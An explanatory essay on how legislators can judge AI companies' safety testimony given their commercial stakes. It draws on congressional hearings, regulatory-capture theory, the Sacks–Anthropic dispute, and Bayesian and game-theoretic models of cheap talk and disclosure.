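# How Policymakers Should Weigh Safety Testimony from Companies with Commercial Stakes

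## What is safety testimony, and why do governments depend on companies for it?

Safety testimony is any statement a company makes to a legislature or an agency about the risks or safeguards of a technology, whether spoken or written, sworn or not. Legislators and officials use it to decide what to regulate and how strictly. The companies that give it stand to gain or lose from these decisions. In artificial intelligence (AI), they are often also the only ones who have seen the evidence.

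A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 shows the difficulty. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told a subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong "it can go quite wrong". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official transcript, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke a licence. OpenAI would have needed a licence too, but it already had a leading model and a testing programme, while a competitor would have had to satisfy the agency while catching up. Altman raised this danger himself, and asked senators to avoid a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, also testified, and used the usual term for the wider danger, regulatory capture, which means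 that regulation is steered toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's.

The warning senators heard might be true, and the proposed remedy might also suit the company giving the warning. Marcus, who sat next to Altman, said Altman's sincerity was plain, but a sincere witness can still prefer the remedy that burdens him least. More regulation is not always in a company's interest, either. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that by May 2025 Altman was among the executives urging senators to take a hands-off approach.

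Companies make three kinds of claim about safety, and Altman's 2023 testimony contains all of them. A reassurance is a claim that the company's own product is safe. Altman said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any widely deployed model of similar capability. A warning is a claim that the technology is dangerous, such as Altman's remark about how wrong things could go. An accusation is a claim that a rival or a foreign firm is the threat. Altman made only mild accusations, such as that clumsy regulation could let China make faster progress, rather than naming a firm and saying what it had done.

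Assurances, warnings and accusations are not equally easy to check. If a company says its product is safe, someone with access can test it. Warnings are often about models that nobody has built yet, and the facts behind an accusation are usually held inside another company or another country.

### How testimony reaches the government

The best-known channel is the committee hearing. In the US Congress, witnesses normally testify by invitation. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, describes how committees choose them. Staff identify candidates and the chair has the final say, though since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses to come.

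Witnesses usually give only a short version of their testimony aloud. Many committees limit speaking time, so the full case is in a written statement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains. Most Senate committees require that statement at least one day ahead, according to Palmer's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2007), so staff may have only a day to check it before questioning begins.

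A witness's spoken and written testimony can differ in important ways. Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for powerful models when he spoke, but his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements". Registration can mean little more than telling the government that a model exists, so a senator who only listened would have heard a stricter proposal than the written one.

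After a hearing, members can send the witness further questions in writing. Four senators sent questions to Altman after the May 2023 hearing, and the printed volume includes the answers. A company answering in writing has time to consult its engineers and lawyers, and nobody can interrupt it. Publication is slow, and that volume is dated 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010) notes that committees commonly print transcripts but don't have to.

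The same volumes also contain material from people who were never questioned. No AI developer testified at a House hearing on 21 May 2025. The four witnesses came from the US Chamber of Commerce, an investment firm and two research and advocacy groups. But the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) also lists letters from two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council. The subcommittee accepted these letters into the record by unanimous consent.

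Before a US agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone, including companies. It usually posts the comments online, though a company can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets. Commenters are not under oath and do not face live questioning.

Private briefings, by contrast, generally leave no public record of what anyone said. Richard Blumenthal, the senator who chaired the 2023 hearing, thanked the witnesses for also meeting senators privately, and later cited a private conversation with Altman as a reason to believe that Altman cared about the long-term risks. Blumenthal added that classified briefings on AI had "abounded" in another committee. Altman mentioned a discussion that same month with the President, the Vice President and senior White House officials.

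Discussion that begins at a public hearing can also move into this private channel. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, and the whole scheme would depend on the answer. Altman offered to follow up with Ossoff's office. When pressed, he gave two examples: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and the ability to help create new biological agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's volume lists no later answer to Ossoff, so if his office did receive a fuller list, the public cannot find it there.

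A company can have good reasons to talk in private, such as needing to describe a security flaw it has not yet fixed. But rivals and outside scientists then have no chance to hear its claims and contradict them.

### Why the evidence sits with the companies

Governments depend on this testimony because companies build, test and run the models, and the evidence from each of these activities stays inside the company. Altman's written statement describes this arrangement, though it presents the details as safety practices. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. It brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour, and arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to do a preliminary study of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. It kept the weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model)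 within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. It also ran the model on its own service, where it could watch for misuse.

That leaves one company with the model, the full test results and the log of what went wrong after release. It also knows what went into the training data, which shapes a model's biases. Marcus complained about this at the hearing: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." The company even decided who could do the outside testing.

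According to the same statement, GPT-4 refuses to produce disallowed content more than 99% of the time. OpenAI's usage policies define "disallowed", and the source cited for the figure is OpenAI's own report on the model. The figure may well be right, but the statement gives a senator no second source for it, and it means little without knowing which requests the testers tried and how hard they tried to get around a refusal.

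Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can find some of its failures. Senator Amy Klobuchar told the hearing that she and her staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an invented address. But an account doesn't show outsiders how often such a failure happens across millions of users, whether the company already knew about it, or what the company's unreleased models can do.

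The other half of the gap is a lack of expert staff. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that without scientific expertise a new agency would be outmatched and companies' scientists would "run circles around" it. Senator Chris Coons said existing regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. In a partly joking exchange, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations for people who could do it. A legislature in that position relies on an interested witness for the evidence, the design of the rule and possibly the names of the regulators.

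### Whom committees call, and when

Congress could offset some of this by calling other witnesses. The best evidence on whom it calls is a dataset by Ban and colleagues, which covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They sorted witnesses into 18 types by the organisation each represented, matching affiliations against about a million names from lobbying registers, donor records and similar sources, and did a good deal of cleaning by hand. About 3% of witnesses had no recorded affiliation.

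Sorting witnesses by affiliation is practical but coarse. Marcus would presumably count as a university witness, although he told the senators that he had also founded AI companies. A professor whose laboratory depends on corporate funding would count the same way.

Federal officials are the largest group of witnesses, at a quarter of the total. Corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups together make up about 17%, twice the share of think tanks and universities. The mix depends heavily on the committee. Officials dominate in the House committees on armed services and foreign affairs, while business witnesses are more common in agriculture, banking, small business, and energy and commerce, the last of which held the 2025 AI hearing. Over the decades, the share from think tanks and universities has risen slowly, while the shares from membership associations and local governments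 have fallen. Roughly a fifth as many witnesses now testify as at the peak in the late 1970s, so there are fewer chances for one to contradict another.

Ban and colleagues also asked when committees want analysis and when they want political support. They argue that a chair who holds a hearing without a bill has not yet taken a public position and is still free to learn. Once there is a bill, the committee needs to know who will support or oppose it, and needs people to help make the case for it. They tested this on about 31,000 House hearings on legislation, comparing hearings with and without a bill while holding constant the committee, the issue and the two-year Congress.

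| Witness type | Share of all witnesses, 1960–2018 | Change in share when a House hearing considers a bill (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | −7.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | −1.9 |
| Corporations | 8.9% | −1.6 |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | +1.9 |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | +3.1 |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | +0.6 |

The pattern fits the argument. Individual companies, like officials and professors, make up a larger share of witnesses early, before the committee has settled on a position, while their trade associations make up a larger share later. The 2023 Senate hearing looks like an early one, because it had no bill before it and Blumenthal called it the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. If the House pattern carries over to the Senate, companies are best represented when members know least and are most open to persuasion.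 Committees may invite companies then for their expertise, but that is also when a company would most want to testify, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Ban and colleagues measured how much analysis these witnesses provide by counting, in House transcripts from 1997 on, the share of a witness's words that matched 134 word stems and symbols such as "data", "cost", "risk" and the percent sign. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest, a gap of about 32 keywords in an average testimony of some 1,900 words. The scores correlated at 0.6 with human judgments on a sample of 100 paragraphs, so the measure does capture a difference in style, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A false percentage scores as well as a true one, and one of the highest-scoring statements in the collection is a witness asking whether a member meant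 "higher costs overall".

Party politics also shapes the witness list. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, federal officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points. Think tanks, universities and Congress's own experts make up the difference, with no measurable gain for corporations. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of their book on the same data, describes hearings as "carefully curated forums" whose organisers choose witnesses to suit their political and legislative goals. Both the company's interests and the committee chair's therefore influence which safety claims are heard.

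Congress once had its own technical staff to help it judge such claims. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment to study new technologies for its committees, and in 1995 a new Republican majority in the House eliminated the office's funding. Ban and colleagues found that the two committees that had used the office most, energy and commerce and science, then turned less to outside experts, even though they had lost this source of advice. The share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities, which had averaged around 7%, fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to other committees in the first Congress after the cut and was still 3.7 points down two Congresses later.

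Two committees are a small sample, and the House cut committee staff everywhere in the same year, so the office's closure may not explain the whole drop. Still, the likely mechanism is that Congress needs someone on staff who already understands the subject to find the right scientist and know what to ask. The study does not report whether company witnesses took the scientists' place.

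## What can a company gain from a safety claim?

A company profits from a safety claim when somebody acts on it. A legislature may pass a rule that hurts the company's competitors, or drop one that would have hurt the company. A customer may take a frightening description of a product as a sign that it works. Companies that oppose regulation and companies that ask for it can both gain in these ways.

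### Warnings and licences

When critics say that companies gain from safety warnings, they usually have licences in mind. In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why an industry might welcome regulation, now known as capture theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can bar newcomers from a market and firms can't, so established firms have a reason to seek rules and then shape them. They often succeed because of an imbalance that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. A few firms share the benefit of a protective rule, so each has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists, while the cost is spread over millions of customers who each lose too little to fight it.

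American aviation is a common example of regulatory capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline), according to *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News. An AI licensing agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023 might not shut out new companies in this way, but if it did, the first companies to get licences would profit.

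### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can also help an established firm without barring anyone, if it burdens competitors more than the firm itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $10 million a year on testing, audits and paperwork. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $5 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million, which may be more than the smaller firm's whole profit.

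The large firm also pays, so it needs something in return. Suppose the small firm closes and all its customers move to the large one, bringing $50 million in new sales. If the large firm keeps more than 20 cents of each new dollar as profit, it ends up richer than before the law. If only half the customers move, it needs to keep more than 40 cents. So for a firm to gain from a rule it supports, the rule has to do more than put a heavier burden on competitors. It has to drive them away or hold them back, and their business has to go to that firm.

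The example also assumes a fixed cost. A fee of 0.2% of revenue would cost the large firm $10 million and the small one only $100,000. Real compliance costs are partly fixed. Testing a given model costs about the same whoever sells it, but monitoring for misuse costs more as the number of users grows.

Some experts doubt that compliance costs matter much at the top of the AI market. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed an economist at a US think tank who said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry doesn't apply "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Compliance costs of $10 million would add only 1% to a $1 billion training run. This is a good objection for companies that train the most capable models from scratch, but a weaker one for companies that further train an existing model at far lower cost.

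Laws usually protect small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, does not apply to developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. With that exemption, the $50 million firm pays nothing and the $5 billion firm still pays its $10 million, so the law slightly favours the small firm.

But the exemption doesn't help a firm that has just outgrown it. For a firm with $500 million in revenue, $10 million is 2%, ten times the share that the largest firm pays, and a firm of that size may be the competitor closest to catching up. Many proposals also cover models above a fixed level of capability or computing power. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball expects a capability that is expensive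 now to cost about a tenth as much within a year, and would regulate the leading companies themselves rather than each model that crosses a threshold.

A rule can also hurt small firms that are exempt from it. Many startups build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. If the rule stopped the original developers from releasing the weights, those startups would lose the models they build on.

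### Open models, export controls and contracts

Critics have repeatedly accused Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, of promoting safety rules to lock in its own dominance. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory government testing for several dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would draw the same accusation. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made it, comparing the plan to drug companies writing approval rules so onerous that no generic drug could reach the market.

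Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models. Capital Brief quotes his position that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" should go through testing. The proposal covers both kinds of model, but its effect on each would depend on the test. Ball points out that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and can't guarantee safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. If the test required safeguards that last after release, closed models could pass but most open ones couldn't, which would benefit Anthropic because it sells closed models. The weakness in open models would still be real, so commercial and safety reasons would support the same test. Amodei's phrase also sets the limit by capability rather than revenue, so the exemption in SB 53 would not automatically carry over.

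Warnings about foreign misuse can lead to export controls. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that Anthropic had urged the White House to tighten controls on chips. Such controls limit the computing power of Chinese competitors, while chipmakers bear most of the direct cost in lost sales. Chipmakers therefore have the opposite incentive, to play down the danger.

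Government contracts are another possible gain, because an agency worried about the security risks of AI may want a supplier that takes them seriously. The US defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million in July 2025. But a safety position can also lose a company this business. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its "red lines" on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated it a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

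Another possible gain is reputation. Axios also expected critics to call Amodei's frightening scenarios a marketing ploy. On this view, customers and investors will take a warning that a model could run a cyberattack as evidence that it is good at programming. The value of this publicity is hard to estimate, because some buyers will be put off by a product that its own maker calls hard to control, and a warning about AI in general also advertises competitors' models.

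### Reassurances and accusations

A company gains from reassuring regulators when doing so prevents a costly delay. The firm in the earlier example, with $5 billion in revenue, might expect a new model to bring in $500 million a year. If regulators held the model back for three months of extra tests, the firm would forgo $125 million in sales, more than twelve times its yearly compliance bill. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the firm gains more from convincing an agency that a model is ready than from burdening a small competitor.

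Safety reassurances can also reduce a company's liability. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised by the government, certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball includes safeguards against lax certifiers, which would need to be effective because a company could avoid paying damages by misleading its certifier.

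Some reassurances are about AI as a whole. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* accuses the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen of paying lobbyists to spread the false claim that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had been "resolved". Andreessen's firm has a large portfolio of AI investments. Ball, who is not enthusiastic about central regulation, wrote in 2025 that researchers still did not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them.

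A company can also offer reassurance through its safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) borrows the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Its examples of avoidance are mostly about data. For instance, a company that trains on synthetic data can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because it generated the data instead of collecting them from people. The paper's examples of change include open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making models behave as intended).

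Yew and Judge's argument about evaluations is the most relevant to testimony. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, in which a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. But they call the science of evaluation "nascent" when binding rules are under discussion. In 2024, Amodei wrote of a California bill that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific and legislation seem less urgent. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its safety policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt the availability of its products.

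Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail, and the two descriptions of evaluation can both be true. A test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but still too unsettled to write into a statute. That would be a reason for flexible law, but it has little bearing on simpler duties such as publishing results. Yew and Judge rely mostly on companies' own documents to show how safety language can weaken oversight, and they don't measure how often that language has changed a lawmaker's mind.

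If American developers come to see Chinese open-weight models as stolen or insecure, some will pay for a closed American model instead. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on technology, made this point about Anthropic in July 2026. He said that calling the Chinese models tainted would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and noted that the US companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on one of them, Kimi K2.5.

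Companies that want fewer rules cite the foreign threat as well. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an arms race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that removing safeguards makes a country less secure.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

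Warnings rarely come from companies alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of coalition he called "bootleggers and Baptists," after two groups that supported laws against Sunday liquor sales in the American South. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because the legal shops closed for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups never had to meet.

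In AI, a researcher who fears a catastrophe and a company that already has a testing department could both support licensing. Opponents of regulation form similar coalitions. Academics who value open science and companies that profit from open models both ask for exemptions. Yew and Judge note that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, saying it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final law included an exemption.

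Yandle's story suggests that a legislator should look at the details on which Baptists and bootleggers would disagree, though it doesn't settle whether closing liquor shops on Sunday was a good idea. Baptists, for example, would want the police to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, people worried about AI catastrophe would want the strictest tests to apply to the leading companies' own models, while a company looking for protection would prefer a rule that its current practices already satisfy.

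### What policy experts worry about

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Their definition of capture excludes cases where a company profits from a rule that also serves the public.

| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews naming it, of 17 |
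|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power, which can shape what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
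| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |

Most of the interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, the form of capture that dominates public debate. One former congressional staffer said large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. The same staffer remembered a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, who gave Congress useful expertise "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals".

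These counts show what a small group of experts found important, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewer also showed people a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. One think-tank executive said that AI companies weren't yet using regulation to keep competitors out because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October 2025.

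### The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist by background and then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. He was replying to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark wrote that signs of situational awareness in AI systems (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) point to something complex inside them that "we can neither fully explain or predict" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*).

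Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published a longer reply. His best argument was that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. Anyone can check the exemption in the law, and it goes directly against the charge that the law was meant to crush startups, though it doesn't protect a competitor whose revenue has passed $500 million.

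Amodei also said that harming startups would make no sense, because Anthropic has tens of thousands of them as customers. This is less convincing, because a company that wants startups to buy access to its model may still not want them to train competing ones. He added that Anthropic had given up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but he gave no amount, so it is unclear how much this cost the company.

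The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and that OpenAI said only after the law passed that it could "live with it". This is further evidence in Anthropic's favour, because if the law protected large developers, one would expect more of them to ask for it. The others may have preferred to let Anthropic take the political risk, but their lack of public support fits capture theory less well than broad support would have.

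Sacks's accusation deserves the same scrutiny. Investors in startups gain when startups face fewer rules, and Wei and colleagues observe that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accusers' own interests. Joe Lonsdale is a more surprising critic because he has invested in Anthropic and could expect to profit if it came to dominate the market. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported his warning in September 2026 that the rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale has other technology interests, so the warning may not entirely work against him financially.

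By that month the argument had moved to a possible slowdown. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks told both companies to slow down if they wished. He objected to their also wanting a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks had a point about the approval process. Government approval can shield a company from lawsuits, so a warning can bring a company the same benefit as a reassurance. But asking for joint action doesn't show that a company is insincere, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, and the danger it fears would arrive anyway.

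### Why a motive proves so little

Even if Sacks was right about why Anthropic gives warnings, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. A company that profits from a warning has a reason to give it whether or not the danger exists, so a legislator can learn little from the warning alone. Learning about the motive should cancel most of the worry the warning caused, but it shouldn't leave the legislator less worried than before the company spoke. The same reasoning applies to reassurances, so Andreessen's investments are no evidence that AI is dangerous.

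A motive also doesn't show that a witness is lying. Some people start or join an AI company because they already believe the technology is dangerous, and later find that the belief is good for business. Others gradually come to believe what suits their employer. Both kinds of witness are sincere, and both could be wrong, so a senator who correctly judges a chief executive to be sincere still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

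It can be unclear whether a proposal would help or hurt the company making it. Under the testing Amodei proposed, the government could block Anthropic's own models. In August 2026, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, including Anthropic, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on the content of the regulation (Fortune, 2026). A legislator can test the second claim by working out who would pay to comply with a particular rule and who could avoid it. A legislator can also believe a company's warning but reject the remedy it proposes.

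## When can a decision-maker learn the truth from an interested witness?

An interested witness is one who gains or loses by what the audience decides. A legislator can still learn from such a witness, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much. It is simplest to use with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

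The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. A company that would profit from a warning gives one with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the legislator's odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

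Now suppose that the warning would hurt the company's business if believed, which makes it a statement against interest. The company might give this warning with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and only 0.02 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 15, so the odds that the danger is real rise to 3.75, and the legislator's belief in it rises to about 79%. These numbers are illustrative, and a real legislator would have to guess them.

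| Effect of the warning on the company | Probability of warning if the danger is real | Probability of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning (from 20%) | Belief after no warning (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Loses from it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

When a company would profit from giving a warning, a legislator learns more from its silence than from a warning. A company that passes up a profitable warning probably has a reason, so the legislator's belief in the danger falls from 20% to 6%. Statements against interest are informative but rare. In this example, the company stays quiet 70% of the time even when the danger is real, so its silence is only slightly reassuring.

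The 79% depends heavily on the 0.02 probability that the company would give the warning when there was no danger. If the company had a hidden way to profit from the warning, that probability might be 0.1. The ratio would then be 3 rather than 15, and the belief would rise only to 43%. American courts face a similar problem when they admit some second-hand statements as evidence because a reasonable person would have made such damaging statements about their own interests only if they were true. This reasoning fails if the speaker was not giving anything up.

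### How much cheap talk can convey

Game theory can explain where probabilities like 0.9 and 0.6 come from. A company chooses its words knowing that the audience will allow for its motives, and the audience knows this.

Much testimony is close to cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a better-informed party can convey this way. In their standard example, a risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A firm knows the risk, and a regulator must choose an action, such as the strictness of a rule, without knowing it. The regulator wants the action to equal the risk. The firm wants it to be higher than the risk by a fixed amount, b, perhaps because strict rules hurt its competitors. Both sides know b, and each side's loss is the square of the distance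 between the action and the one it wanted.

The firm can't convey the exact risk. Suppose it always wants an action 0.1 higher than the true risk, and the regulator believes every report. If the risk is 0.4, the firm wants an action of 0.5, so it reports a risk of 0.5. A regulator who expects this will subtract 0.1 from every report. The firm will then report 0.6, and the regulator will need to subtract more.

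But the firm can sometimes convey whether the risk is low or high. Call the cutoff between the two messages c. A regulator who hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and c, so it chooses the middle of that range, c/2. A regulator who hears "high" chooses (1 + c)/2. The messages are credible only if a firm whose risk is exactly c doesn't care which one it sends. That firm wants an action of c + b, so c + b must be halfway between the regulator's two actions:

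c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the regulator's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. A firm whose risk is 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, so it would like to exaggerate a little. But reporting "high" would bring an action of 0.65, which is much stricter than it wants, so it admits that the risk is low. Vague messages can be honest because they don't let the firm exaggerate only slightly.

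The firm can send more distinct messages when it and the regulator want more similar things. If b is the gap between what they want, an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour) with N distinct messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the firm can send at most two. A firm with b = 0.05 can send up to three, and one with b = 0.01 can send up to seven. If b is 0.25 or more, the firm conveys nothing, and the regulator chooses 0.5 whatever it hears.

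Even vague messages from an interested firm can help a regulator. With b = 0.1, hearing one of two vague messages reduces the regulator's average squared error by 63% compared with hearing nothing. If the firm wants strict rules, "low" narrows the risk to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7, so the firm is more informative when it plays a danger down. If the firm wants lax rules, the pattern reverses, and its admissions of high risk are more precise. Both cases are a milder version of the statement against interest, because the firm is more informative when its message runs against its interest.

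There is also always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the firm says, so the firm has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel found that, before the firm learns the risk, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will reach it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

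Penalties for lying improve matters only if they are large enough. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) gave the sender an additional way to communicate, in which misreporting was penalized. As the penalty shrank toward zero, the results approached those for pure cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) found that under larger penalties senders nearly always exaggerate, and those with the most extreme information all make the same maximum claim.

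Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime in the United States, so witnesses who lie risk prosecution. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a chief executive didn't believe a forecast about a model nobody has built. Falsely claiming that the company ran a particular test last March is much riskier.

### Why a sceptical audience can force disclosure

Companies also have documents, test results and logs. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a company can withhold but can't falsify without being caught. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that an audience can sometimes get all of this evidence without the power to demand it.

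Suppose a model has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each score equally likely. The company knows the score and can publish or withhold it, but can't fake it. It wants its audience to think the score is as high as possible, and everyone knows the company has a score.

1. If no company published, the audience would assume the average score, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing, so they do.
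2. The audience now knows that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3, and assumes the average of those, 2. A company with a 3 therefore publishes.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so a company with a 2 publishes.
4. Only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain from publishing. The audience knows this and reads silence as a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. Vague answers don't help the company either. If it truthfully says that its score is "at least 3", the audience concludes that the score is 3, because a company with a higher score would have said "at least 4".

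A truthful but selective statement can mislead someone who doesn't consider what it leaves out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model will cost less over its lifetime than some of the competing models the buyer has considered. The chart may be accurate, but a sceptical buyer would wonder about the competitors that aren't on it. A legislator could likewise ask about the missing rivals when a company compares its model with those of only two.

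### How companies get away with silence

In practice companies withhold a great deal, and theorists have several explanations. One is that the audience may not know whether the company has any evidence. A company that has run no test can't prove that it hasn't, so a company with a bad result can pretend it never tested. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, traces the analysis of this case to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

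Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the company in the example has tested its model. Companies with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. The audience can't tell them from untested companies, whose models would score 3 on average, so it assumes a score of about 2.6 for every silent company. A company with a 3 still publishes, because 3 is better than 2.6. If the chance of a test is 90%, the audience assumes a score of about 1.7 for every silent company, so even a company with a 2 publishes, and only those with a 1 keep quiet.

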